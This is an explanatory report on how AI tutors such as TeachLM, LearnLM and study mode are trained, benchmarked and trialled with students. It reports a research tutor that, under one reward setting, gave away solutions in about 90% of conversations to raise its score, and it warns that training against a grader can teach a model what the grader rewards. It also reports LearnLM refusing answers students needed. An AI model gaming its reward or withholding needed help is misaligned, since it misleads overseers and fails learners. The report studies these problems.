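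### TeachLM and records of real tutoring

The tutoring company Polygence trained TeachLM on records of its own tutors' sessions. Perczel and colleagues drew on more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions in over 150 subjects. A student typically works with a tutor for four to six months on a project such as a research paper or a podcast, so the records show how a tutor gets to know a student over time, which a single scripted conversation can't. Tutors spent up to a quarter of the first session building rapport and were still doing so in the last one.

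The company recorded each speaker on a separate audio track, which made it easier to tell them apart in the transcript. It told participants about the recording at the start of each call and left out those who had opted out. It then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct grammar, merge consecutive remarks by one speaker, and remove tutors' personal anecdotes and interjections such as "yeah" and "uh-huh". TeachLM therefore learned from AI-edited transcripts of real sessions, with few of the interruptions of ordinary talk.

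Polygence fine-tuned the models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. It used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters (the numbers that determine what a model writes) and so costs much less than retraining the whole model.

The team also needed a simulated student to test a tutor over a long conversation. Telling an ordinary model to play one gave poor results. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 66 words per message, compared with about 26 for real students talking to GPT-4, and asked more than four times as many questions. The team therefore fine-tuned Gemini on the students' side of the transcripts. Each transcript carried a code for its project, and giving the model that code later made it talk more like that student. As training went on, its messages became closer in length and style to those of real students.

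The researchers chose ten of these simulated students and typically ran ten conversations with each, which gave 100 conversations per test. They compared models with human tutors on six measures.

| Measure | Human tutors | Models before fine-tuning | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% | Roughly doubled |
| Words per tutor message | 72 | Mostly 150–300 | Fell |
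| Questions per message that contained any | 1.5 | Typically 3–4 | Settled between 1 and 2 |
| Messages before the tutor ended the session | 150–160 | Mostly 30–80 | Rose by about 50% |
| Share of known facts about the student that the tutor drew out | 100% by definition | Mostly 40–45% | Rose, but stayed far below 100% |
| Checked coding skills before a coding project | Almost always | Mostly 50–80% | Rose |

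The paper gives most of the fine-tuned models' scores only in charts. The simple measures improved quickly, but the models took much longer to learn to find out about the student. GPT-4o was an exception on the number of questions, because the version Polygence used was already asking only about 1.3 at a time.

These results show that TeachLM talks more like Polygence's tutors. They are weaker evidence that it teaches better, because the simulated students and the tutor were trained on the same company's sessions, and any mannerisms they share could raise the scores. Perczel and colleagues describe the measures as proxies that a model could pass by following simple rules, such as always asking about coding experience. An earlier trial on Polygence's platform had linked more student talk to greater confidence and satisfaction, but neither of these outcomes measures knowledge. The human check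 on TeachLM was also limited, because members of the team posed as students.

Google and Polygence reached opposite conclusions about human tutoring data. Their sources may explain part of the difference, since Google paid strangers to hold text chats, while Polygence's students had months of their own work at stake. Polygence also treats a human tutor's habits as the target, whereas Google thought an AI tutor should behave differently. Copying human tutors has a drawback. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) discusses one set of real tutoring transcripts in which roughly 29% of tutors' moves were telling students answers or solving problems alongside them.

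### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Reinforcement learning can also reward a tutor for what a student does afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it tutor another AI model on maths problems. They scored each whole conversation with the formula

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ

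The first term, r_sol, is the share of the student model's attempts at the problem that are correct after the conversation. The second, r_ped, is 1 if all the AI judges accept the teaching and 0 if any of them rejects it, for example because the tutor gave the answer away. The researchers choose λ, the size of the penalty for a rejection. Suppose hints raise the student's success rate to 60%, while telling it the answer raises the rate to 90%. With λ = 0, the reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for hinting. With λ = 0.75, the reward for telling drops to 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, below the 0.6 for hinting. In the experiment, a tutor trained with λ = 0 raised the student's success rate by 36 percentage points but gave away the solution in about 90% of conversations. With λ = 0.75, the gain was 25 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 11% of conversations. The tutor is a research model, not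 a deployed assistant, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had not tested it with real students.

Their formula rewards a tutor for revealing the answer, because the student retries the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, and then subtracts a penalty for revealing it. Macina and colleagues, from the same group at ETH Zurich, instead give their simulated student a new version of the problem and show it only its own side of the conversation. The reward is the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 40% to 70% counts as 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, with a deduction if the tutor is wordy. A tutor that states something false or hands over the solution gets a fixed penalty instead.

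The researchers expected the harder test to discourage the tutor from giving away solutions, but the test was not enough by itself. When they removed the penalty from a small version of the tutor, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% under the full method. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the penalty and 0.25 with it. Giving away the solution no longer helped the tutor but did no harm either, so nothing in training discouraged it. The comparison used one model size and one training run per condition, and the student was again a language model without human memory or moods.

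A better simulated student might make such rewards more useful. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and maths. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. As a proof of concept, they used a simulator to reward a chess tutor, which expert players rated as more accurate and more personal than a tutor trained against GPT-5.4. The chess simulators moved to the recommended answer 91% of the time after receiving guidance. Real students may be more stubborn, so a tutor trained with these simulators could learn too little about what to do when an explanation fails.

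### What obedience leaves to the writer

Google's approach makes a model more reliable at following teaching instructions, but someone still has to write good ones. Seven months before Google adopted this approach, its own researchers had found most teaching too nuanced to put into a prompt. If a teacher tells the tutor to withhold all help until a student's third attempt, a model trained this way is more likely to do so even when the student is lost.

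There are some signs of this drawback. One expert who played a student in Google's tests complained that LearnLM was too reluctant to give answers when the student clearly needed them. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, an experimental LearnLM 2.0 gave away the solution in fewer than 1% of conversations, but the student's success rose by only 4 points. They suggested that LearnLM might be too strict about not giving answers. However, their test favours tutors that give answers, which may partly explain why the gain was so small.

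Macina and colleagues tested more directly how much the writer matters. They gave the same models a plain tutoring prompt and then one that spelled out the criteria for good tutoring. An AI judge scored 100 simulated conversations under each prompt, from 0 to 1, on rigour (here, pushing students to justify their reasoning) and on avoiding too much help. The researchers trained their own tutor, EDUARDO-27B, from Qwen3.8-27B with the reward for a student's later success.

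| Model | Rigour, plain prompt | Rigour, detailed prompt | Avoiding too much help, plain prompt | Avoiding too much help, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The detailed prompt nearly doubled, or more than doubled, every general model's rigour score. Because it contained the judge's own criteria, it matched the marking scheme more closely than real teachers' instructions usually will. Even so, the differences are large. Capable models can evidently tutor much better than they do under a plain prompt, but a person who does not know what to ask for will miss most of the improvement.

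EDUARDO did comparatively well with the plain prompt because it had already learned some teaching behaviour in training. But the detailed prompt barely changed its mix of teaching moves, and the Claude and Gemini models overtook it on both measures. EDUARDO also never asked students to work independently, a fault introduced by its training. Each training conversation ended after one problem, before independent practice could increase the reward. A school that uses an instruction-following model can add a line asking for independent work, but it may have to wait for the developer to retrain the model if the habit comes from training.

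Google's choice therefore suits schools and education companies with the expertise to write and test their instructions. It is less useful to a teacher who writes two lines of instructions before class, or to a student studying alone. Guided Learning spares students from writing instructions, but it requires Google to choose a version of good teaching for everyone who turns the mode on, which Google declined to do when training the model.

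## How is the quality of tutoring judged?

A computer can check "x = 2 or x = 3" against an answer key, but it can't check a hint this way because the right hint depends on the student. "Both numbers need a minus sign" may be just enough help for a student who is close to giving up, but too much for one who was about to notice the mistake. Developers have therefore relied mainly on experts who compare whole conversations, and increasingly on AI models that apply written criteria. Both methods test whether a model behaves like a good tutor, not whether its users learn more.

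### How Google sets up a comparison

Google's main method comes from its December 2024 report, *LearnLM*. The team wrote 49 scenarios, drawing on uses that schools, education companies and Google's product teams described. Each scenario includes a subject, a learning goal, an opening message, the tutor's system instructions, and a persona and plan for the person playing the learner.

In one scenario, a learner in an introductory Python course has written a program to count the vowels and consonants in a sentence, but it misses capital vowels and counts punctuation as consonants. The learner wants a quick fix, gives minimal replies and shows no working, but the tutor is not allowed to give away code. In another, a nervous student whose first language is not English practises algebra, and the player checks whether the tutor offers encouragement and simplifies its English.

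People with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience played the learners. After training and a quiz, each player chose a scenario and acted it out twice, once with LearnLM and once with a competing model, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both models received the same instructions, materials and opening message. Each conversation had to last at least ten messages and usually lasted about twenty.

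A second group of experts with the same qualifications then reviewed the transcripts. Each reviewer read one conversation and answered 31 questions about it, most of which were statements to agree or disagree with, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." After doing the same for the other conversation, the reviewer compared the two tutors on five points, including which taught better and which followed its instructions better. About three reviewers assessed each pair. Google collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments. The report gives 186 players and 248 reviewers in its overview, but 168 and 228 in its detailed description.

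### From ratings to a preference strength

Reviewers compared the tutors on a seven-point scale from −3 (the other tutor was much better) through 0 (about the same) to +3 (LearnLM was much better). If six reviewers gave +3, +2, +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average would be +1, meaning LearnLM was "slightly better".

A preference strength is this average expressed as a percentage. The report doesn't give the conversion, but Google presumably divided by the maximum of 3, so that 100% would mean every reviewer chose "much better". The six ratings then give 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 33%. The same ratings give a higher figure if we count the reviewers who preferred LearnLM, who were four out of six (67%), or 80% if we leave out the tie.

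Google estimated its averages with a statistical model that allows for differences between reviewers and between scenarios. LearnLM's preference strength was 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Google did divide by 3, reviewers on average found LearnLM slightly better than GPT-4o, by about 0.9 points on the scale, and its lead was only about 0.3 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.4 over Gemini 1.5 Pro.

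All four models are now old, so these results are little help in choosing an assistant today. Google called the comparison reasonably fair only at a specific moment, because developers had released new versions since the evaluation began. Its LearnLM version dated from November 2024, and the competing versions from June to September. The result against Gemini 1.5 Pro is still informative because Google built LearnLM from that model, so the 13% reflects the effect of the added teaching data.

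The expert reviewers also gave LearnLM the highest marks in every category of the questionnaire, with its largest leads in active learning, metacognition and curiosity. But all four models averaged positive marks in every category, so the reviewers considered even the ordinary models of 2024 passable tutors when given good instructions.

### The Arena for Learning

Google ran a larger contest in May 2025, after adding LearnLM's abilities to Gemini 2.5. It was an arena, a contest in which people compare two unnamed models head to head. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* reports that 189 educators held separate conversations with each model, again guided by 49 scenarios. Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, sends the same messages to both models, which doesn't work for tutoring because a tutor's question changes what the student says next. The educators produced 1,333 pairs of conversations,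 and 206 experts reviewed them, with an average of 3.2 reviews per pair.

This time Google reported win rates without ties, the measure that gave 80% in the example above. Across all its match-ups, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 73.2%. When reviewers said which tutor had taught better, the results were:

| Opponent | Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 81.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.2% |
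| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o (the version then running in the ChatGPT app) | 61.0% |

OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o finished more than 20 points apart, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the version a student uses. Google also used the Elo rating system from chess to rank the models by their wins and losses. ChatGPT-4o came second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 tied for third, and the older GPT-4o came last.

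Reviewers also rated each tutor on 25 statements, grouped under Google's five principles of learning science. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other models on all five, scoring 84.4% for inspiring active learning, 82.9% for stimulating curiosity, 82.8% for deepening metacognition, 82.1% for managing cognitive load and 82.0% for adapting to the learner. These percentages are positions on a scale from −3 to +3. A score of 82.1% is about +2, meaning the typical reviewer agreed, though not strongly, with statements praising the tutor.

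Google left the companies' learning modes out of the arena to compare the models themselves. Every model got the scenario's instructions and ran in the same plain chat window. The results therefore apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions that Google's team wrote, not to Guided Learning or study mode, which both launched a few months later. In early September 2026, Google still cited this arena in its summary of the evidence for LearnLM and listed no expert comparison of newer models.

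### When players and reviewers disagree

The people who played the learners favoured Google's models less than the reviewers did. In 2024, they preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 2025, they rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals, while reviewers of the same conversations clearly favoured Gemini.

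Google's explanation is that what students find helpful at the time often differs from good teaching. One educator wrote that a lazy student would have loved ChatGPT-4o, but that it was "not good at all" from a tutor's point of view. If Google is right, the people playing students were reacting partly to what felt helpful, and the reviewers are the better judges of teaching.

Slow replies may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Players in the arena often complained that one tutor was slow, and some reported waits of several minutes. Google masked the models' names in its summary of these comments, but one of the quotations appears elsewhere in the paper with the names included, and the slow tutor is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google ran Gemini on internal test equipment and reported no delays with the other companies' models. The reviewers only read transcripts, so they never had to wait.

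A more basic objection to the method is that the players were not learners. A teacher pretending not to understand factorising already knows where the hint leads, so the conversation can't show whether the hint would have worked. Google replies that scenarios make comparisons repeatable, whereas unguided conversations tend to meander. Reviewers also judged that players had followed their scenario in 93.2% of the 2024 transcripts, but this can't show that a real student would have been confused in the same places or made the same mistakes.

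A small side study in *LearnLM* used participants who were closer to real learners. Google had 18 medical students act out medical scenarios with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine doctors who teach reviewed the transcripts. The doctors consistently preferred LearnLM, by 6.1% for its teaching. The students' average ratings also favoured LearnLM, most strongly for how enjoyable it was (9.9%), but there were too few students for a decisive result.

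Experts may also reward tutoring that only looks good. A reviewer can confirm from a transcript that a tutor asked questions and used bullet points, both of which are on Google's questionnaire, without knowing whether they helped. The crudest version of this problem is rewarding a single behaviour, such as never giving away the answer, which Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, says most tutoring benchmarks do. Google's questionnaire guards against this by having reviewers also rate whether the tutor avoided withholding information unproductively and whether it changed its approach when a student was stuck.

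*LearnLM* defends its principles as broadly agreed and based on evidence, but concedes that it is unclear how well high marks translate into learning. The experts' preferences are good evidence that experienced teachers would approve of a model's behaviour. A school could reasonably use them to rule out a tutor that simply gives answers, but they are a poor basis for predicting exam results.

### Benchmarks that models mark

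Reviews by hundreds of experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have built tests that an AI model can mark. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 tutoring exercises at high-school level and slightly above, in six science and maths subjects. It was built by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. More than half of the exercises include an image, such as a photo of handwritten working. The model being tested has to explain something again to a confused student, assess a student's work, or give a hint without revealing the answer.

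Experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each exercise. Critical criteria are worth 5 points and minor ones 1 point, while some serious faults deduct 5 points. A reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum it could earn.

For example, the task might be to write a hint for the student who answered "2 and 3" to the quadratic. Under a set of invented criteria, a reply earns 5 points for identifying the problem with the sum, 1 for asking a guiding question and 1 for sounding encouraging, and loses 5 for revealing the final answer. A friendly hint that asks what 2 and 3 add up to, and notes that the total should be −5, scores 7 out of 7, or 100%. A friendly reply that explains the problem with the sum and then states both roots scores 5 + 1 − 5 = 1 out of 7, or about 14%.

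The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, includes more recent models than the paper. A selection shows how little most of them differ:

| Model | Score (margin of error about ±1) |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% |

The scores in Scale Labs' original test are too harsh a verdict on everyday tutoring, because the researchers kept an exercise only if at least three of five leading models scored under 50% on it. This removed the exercises that most models handled well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.7%, which Scale Labs takes to mean that even the best model failed nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria.

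The selection of exercises makes the lack of progress since 2025 more surprising, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models used to choose them, which should have lowered its score compared with later models, yet it scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better general ability apparently doesn't bring better tutoring, at least by these criteria. Meta's Muse Spark is the exception, with a lead of 12 points. Meta has held a large stake in Scale AI since 2025. This isn't evidence of favouritism, but an independent test would make the lead more convincing.

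*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) tested some newer and faster models by having each one write the next reply in existing tutoring conversations and scoring the replies with an automatic grader called FATE.

| Model | Notices the mistake | Locates it | Gives guidance | Makes the next step clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 63.5% |
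| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98.0% | 75.5% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 77.5% | 90.5% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 46.5% |

All four nearly always notice when a student has made a mistake. They are much worse at making clear what the student should do next, and Claude is the weakest at this. In TutorBench, however, Claude models gave better hints than the others. The two evaluations tested different Claude versions and defined a good hint differently. A reply that leaves the student more to work out may score well for active learning but badly for a clear next step.

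Both benchmarks also score a single reply to a fixed conversation, so neither can show how a model responds when a student keeps asking for the answer. *SafeTutors* (2026) compared single replies with longer conversations and found that the rate of pedagogical harm, or teaching behaviour it classed as risky for the learner, was about 60 percentage points higher in the longer conversations.

### Can a model mark a model?

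TutorBench's judge is Claude Sonnet 4, and it may share the faults of the models it grades. If both the tutor and the judge misread a minus sign in a photo of homework, the judge will accept the tutor's wrong correction. It may also mistake a fluent explanation for a clear one.

The main protection is that a human expert has already decided what good teaching is, so the judge only has to check a specific point, such as whether the reply reveals the final answer. Srinivasa and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts on 250 exercises. The agreement score between the judge and humans was 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 between humans. The judge is itself a Claude model, but the Claude models scored below Google's and OpenAI's in the paper.

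These checks make gross errors or favouritism unlikely, but an average can hide weakness on the criteria that matter most for teaching. *SIT-Eval* (2026), which introduces another tutoring test, cites earlier research in which model judges detected surface qualities but missed scaffolding and the handling of mistakes. To address this, it tests the judge on replies that people have labelled good or bad for each teaching rule, and corrects the judge until it marks them accurately.

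Using a second judge from a different company also helps. In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026), GPT-4o-mini marks tutors' conversations with simulated students who drift off task or try to game the tutor, and Claude 3.5 Haiku re-marks 200 of the transcripts. Agreement between two models helps rule out faults specific to one of them, but not faults they share, so a sample of human ratings is still necessary. This test includes one.

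### When the developer sets the test

Google wrote the arena's scenarios, chose the principles, recruited the reviewers and entered its own model. Every scenario contains teaching instructions, so the contest rewarded models for following them, which Google had trained its model to do.

Google can fairly reply that schools and education companies had asked for this skill, that all the models got identical instructions and that the reviewers didn't know which model was which. It also published the full questionnaire and several scenarios from the 2024 version, so critics can check whether the questions are reasonable, and most are. But whoever decided what the reviewers should look for still influences their judgments, even when the models' names are hidden.

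Google's choice of judge for a second test is harder to defend. Alongside the arena, it ran a test from Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of online lessons, that measures whether models notice mistakes in students' maths. The original test used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the replies. Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, and the same model came first with 87.4%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 85.8%. With a lead this small, a slight bias in the judge could have changed the order.

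TutorBench scored four of the arena's models with different exercises and criteria, so it provides an outside check on the arena's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of the four on both tests. GPT-4o came last on both, by a wide margin on TutorBench. On TutorBench, o3 finished only three points behind Gemini, but arena reviewers preferred Gemini's teaching to o3's about three times in four. One arena participant found o3 intimidating and said it treated a teenager like an adult, which might matter more over a whole conversation than in a single reply. Google's choice of criteria could also explain part of the difference. Because the tests produced the same first and last places, Google's result is unlikely to be merely a product of its own test, though the size of Gemini's lead is less certain.

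### OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI has proposed following real students over months. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) describes the five-part Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which OpenAI developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford's SCALE Initiative.

1. System instructions set how ChatGPT teaches. They don't measure anything themselves, but they let researchers try one teaching approach against another.
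2. Learning interaction classifiers search conversations, with identifying details removed, for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and error correction. One such moment might be when the student changes "2 and 3" to "−2 and −3".
3. Learning quality graders score each moment on whether the student achieved the goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles. If ChatGPT supplied the minus signs itself, a grader might record success on the first count and failure on the second.
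4. Longitudinal learning graders follow the same student across conversations. They could show, for example, that the student asked for the answer after one attempt in September but kept trying for longer by December.
5. Standardised cognitive and metacognitive measures test abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory. They come from outside OpenAI, and students take them through ChatGPT before, during and after the period of use.

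The suite reports results for individual learners and whole groups, including how much students direct their own studies and how long they keep working on a difficult problem. Schools can add exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records.

The last part is the best established, because OpenAI says it uses tests that others have already validated. The classifiers and graders are new, and the announcement doesn't include figures on how often they agree with teachers. Srinivasa and colleagues reported a similar check for TutorBench's judge. OpenAI said that validation was under way through a randomised trial. An earlier trial of study mode, which prompted the work, measured exam scores and didn't validate the suite.

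The Estonian study is meant to provide much of the missing evidence. It covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and OpenAI's partners will adapt students' use of ChatGPT to the local curriculum. Unlike the actors in Google's expert reviews, these students have real gaps in their knowledge and real exams to sit. The study can also show whether good habits last beyond a single session. The March announcement contains no results from Estonia, and it leaves unclear how researchers assign students to different conditions and whether this study is the randomised trial it mentions.

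It would be most valuable to know whether the quality graders' scores predict how well students later do without ChatGPT. If they do, developers could use the graders to compare new versions quickly instead of waiting a term for exam results. Persistent students are likely both to have high-scoring conversations and to do well unaided, so researchers would need to randomly assign students to different teaching instructions, which the suite's first part makes possible. They could then check whether the version with higher scores also produced better results.

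This check is more urgent because OpenAI also intends to use the suite to improve its models. Training a model to raise a grader's score may teach it what the grader rewards without making it a better tutor. The outside tests and exams are the best protection against that, provided students take them without ChatGPT's help.

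## Do students learn more with these products than without them?

Few studies have measured well whether AI helps students learn. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, from Stanford University (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), reviews a collection of more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and rates only 20 as giving strong evidence that an AI tool had caused a difference. None of those 20 tested students in American schools. Much of the research covered short periods, sometimes a single 20-minute session.

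In the strong studies, students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they could use AI, but results were mixed once they had to work alone. Tools that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of answers looked more promising than general assistants, which is encouraging for learning modes.

Three randomised trials have tested study mode, LearnLM and Guided Learning with real students, and the company behind each model helped run its trial. Stanford's collection ended in October 2025, too early to include the results on study mode and Guided Learning. The LearnLM trial is one of the 20, according to *Launched*, an announcement by Eedi, the British maths platform that hosted the trial.

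### Study mode against web search

OpenAI ran its trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated search summaries turned off. Two other groups used versions of study mode that guided them in slightly different ways. OpenAI balanced the versions across the two subjects so that an easier exam would not make one version look better.

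Students were meant to study for about 40 minutes before each exam. Some used study mode less than others. OpenAI's main results are intention-to-treat effects, which compare students by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how much they used study mode. OpenAI also adjusted for differences in earlier coursework, study habits, confidence and familiarity with AI.

In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than those using web search, and the result was consistent for both versions of study mode. The 15% is relative, so the gap would be 9 marks if the web search group averaged 60 out of 100, and 6 marks if it averaged 40. Comparing the gap with effects measured in standard deviations would also require knowing how widely the scores spread.

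In neuroscience, the study mode groups did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI reports that onboarding and technical problems reduced the time some students spent with study mode. That may explain the weaker result, though a college that adopted study mode might have similar problems.

The neuroscience trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, so its result doesn't show that study mode was useless. If 200 students used study mode and 100 searched the web, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 0.24 SD in either direction, before any adjustment. Many worthwhile teaching methods have smaller effects than that.

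The same caution applies to the microeconomics result. If study mode had no effect in either subject, and OpenAI tested for an effect on each exam separately at the usual 5% threshold, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one exam appeared to show an effect. The agreement between the two versions is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI compared both with the same group of web searchers.

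OpenAI published these findings as early results in March 2026, while it was still analysing the data, and acknowledged that whether the gains last matters more. So far, the trial gives some reason to think that an hour with study mode before an economics exam can help students more than an hour with a search engine. But it doesn't show whether study mode works better than an ordinary chatbot, which can also explain supply and demand, because no group in the trial had one.

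### LearnLM against hints and human tutors

The LearnLM trial had a tougher comparison group, experienced teachers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, who used Eedi in maths lessons for seven weeks in May and June 2025. Google and Eedi jointly ran the trial. Eedi's research funders include the Walton Family Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation and Schmidt Futures.

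Eedi teaches through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's wrong answer probably shows what they misunderstood. In the trial, students received help when they answered a unit's first question incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint about the misconception and 74 to tutoring by text chat.

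Each time a student in the tutoring group needed help, the platform also randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor could send LearnLM's draft, edit it or replace it. The same 17 tutors did both jobs. Students knew that tutors might use AI, but the chat window looked the same either way.

LearnLM had instructions to be brief and Socratic, to ask one question at a time and not to give the answer. It also received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, which is much more information than a general assistant usually has when a student types in a homework problem.

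The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. A later review found no harmful messages and five factual errors. In one, LearnLM asked for three numbers when it should have asked for two.

Tutors most often edited LearnLM's drafts to change the pace. These edits made up 44.3% of all edits and affected about one draft in nine. LearnLM often asked students who had reached the right answer to explain it, and the tutors let them move on. One tutor described the typical student reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Study mode is also instructed to do this kind of check after a correct answer, but it has no human supervisor to cut the check short.

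| What students got right after help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first row is weak evidence of learning, since a student who has just discussed a question should be able to answer it. The last row matters most because the next unit covered a new topic and the student began it without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the researchers' statistical model. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%.

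The advantage over hints was clearer, at 10.1 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4. But this comparison may be biased, because students who cancelled a chat before it began got a hint instead, and the researchers counted their results under hints. If impatient students cancelled most often, hints would look less effective than they are. Cancelling should not have distorted the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors, because students did not yet know which they would get.

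The test on the new topic was a single multiple-choice question, which a student could get right a quarter of the time by guessing. The researchers counted it only if the student reached it on the same day, and Eedi's units build on one another, so the test measured only short-term transfer to closely related material.

Not every tutoring session led to such a question, so the researchers had a next-unit result for 75% of sessions with human tutors and 70% of those with LearnLM. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, said that students' conversations with supervised LearnLM were longer on average. If longer chats meant that only quicker students reached the next unit that day, the results would overstate LearnLM's benefit. The extra time might also have helped students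 regardless of who wrote the messages.

Groot has offered two other explanations for LearnLM's lead. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, she suggests that human tutors spotted the misconception and fixed it as fast as possible, while LearnLM made students work out where they had gone wrong. She told reporters that the key was detailed information about each student's previous 20 weeks of work. The prompt printed in the paper contains less information, mainly the student's year group, an ability figure and a predicted quiz score. There is not much evidence yet for either explanation.

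The trial also can't show how LearnLM would do alone, because a tutor approved every message that students received. *Research Notes*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, nevertheless concludes that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, often when a student was losing patience. Without the tutors, students would probably have faced more unwanted questions, and some might have given up.

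Whether AI can match human teachers more generally is far from settled. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports a study that found AI tutors less effective than human teachers, and describes one tool's difficulty giving students high-quality feedback.

### Eedi's larger trial

The researchers switched students between LearnLM and human tutors, which made the comparison efficient but made it impossible to separate any lasting effects of the two. Eedi designed its second trial with Google DeepMind to fix this. Under the trial's public registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Eedi Labs, 2026), each student must stay in one group throughout. The main measure is STAR Maths, another company's standardised test, which students take before and after the trial. Eedi launched the trial in spring 2026 with 1,525 students at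 ten UK schools.

When students make a mistake, one group gets Eedi's usual videos and practice questions, and another chats with a human tutor. The other two groups chat with an AI tutor that is given the question and the misconception. For one of them, the AI also gets the student's history, including past mistakes and what the class is studying. This tests Groot's second explanation directly. A human tutor still checks every AI message, so the trial won't show what an unsupervised AI tutor can do either.

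Eedi first expected results in summer 2026, then by September, but none have come to light so far. Groot predicted that students given the usual content would do worst, and hoped that those whose AI had their history would do best. If the study finds no difference between the two AI groups, the history may still help, because Eedi Labs expected only a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between them, though the study would almost certainly detect one of 0.2 SD.

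A single term may also be too short to show an effect. Eedi had earlier tested its platform, without the new AI tutor, in a two-year trial with 3,448 students in 20 schools, which outside researchers evaluated. Students using the platform did no better than the comparison group after six months, but they were 0.17 SD ahead after a year and about 0.3 SD ahead after two. Another trial found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Eedi attributes the weaker result to teachers who set homework on the platform but rarely used it in class.

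J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi's AI tutoring planned for 2026–27, with around 5,900 students and a particular focus on those from low-income families.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Google's largest trial so far used the ordinary Gemini app, with no tutor approving each message. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports on 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. Google led the project, and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported it.

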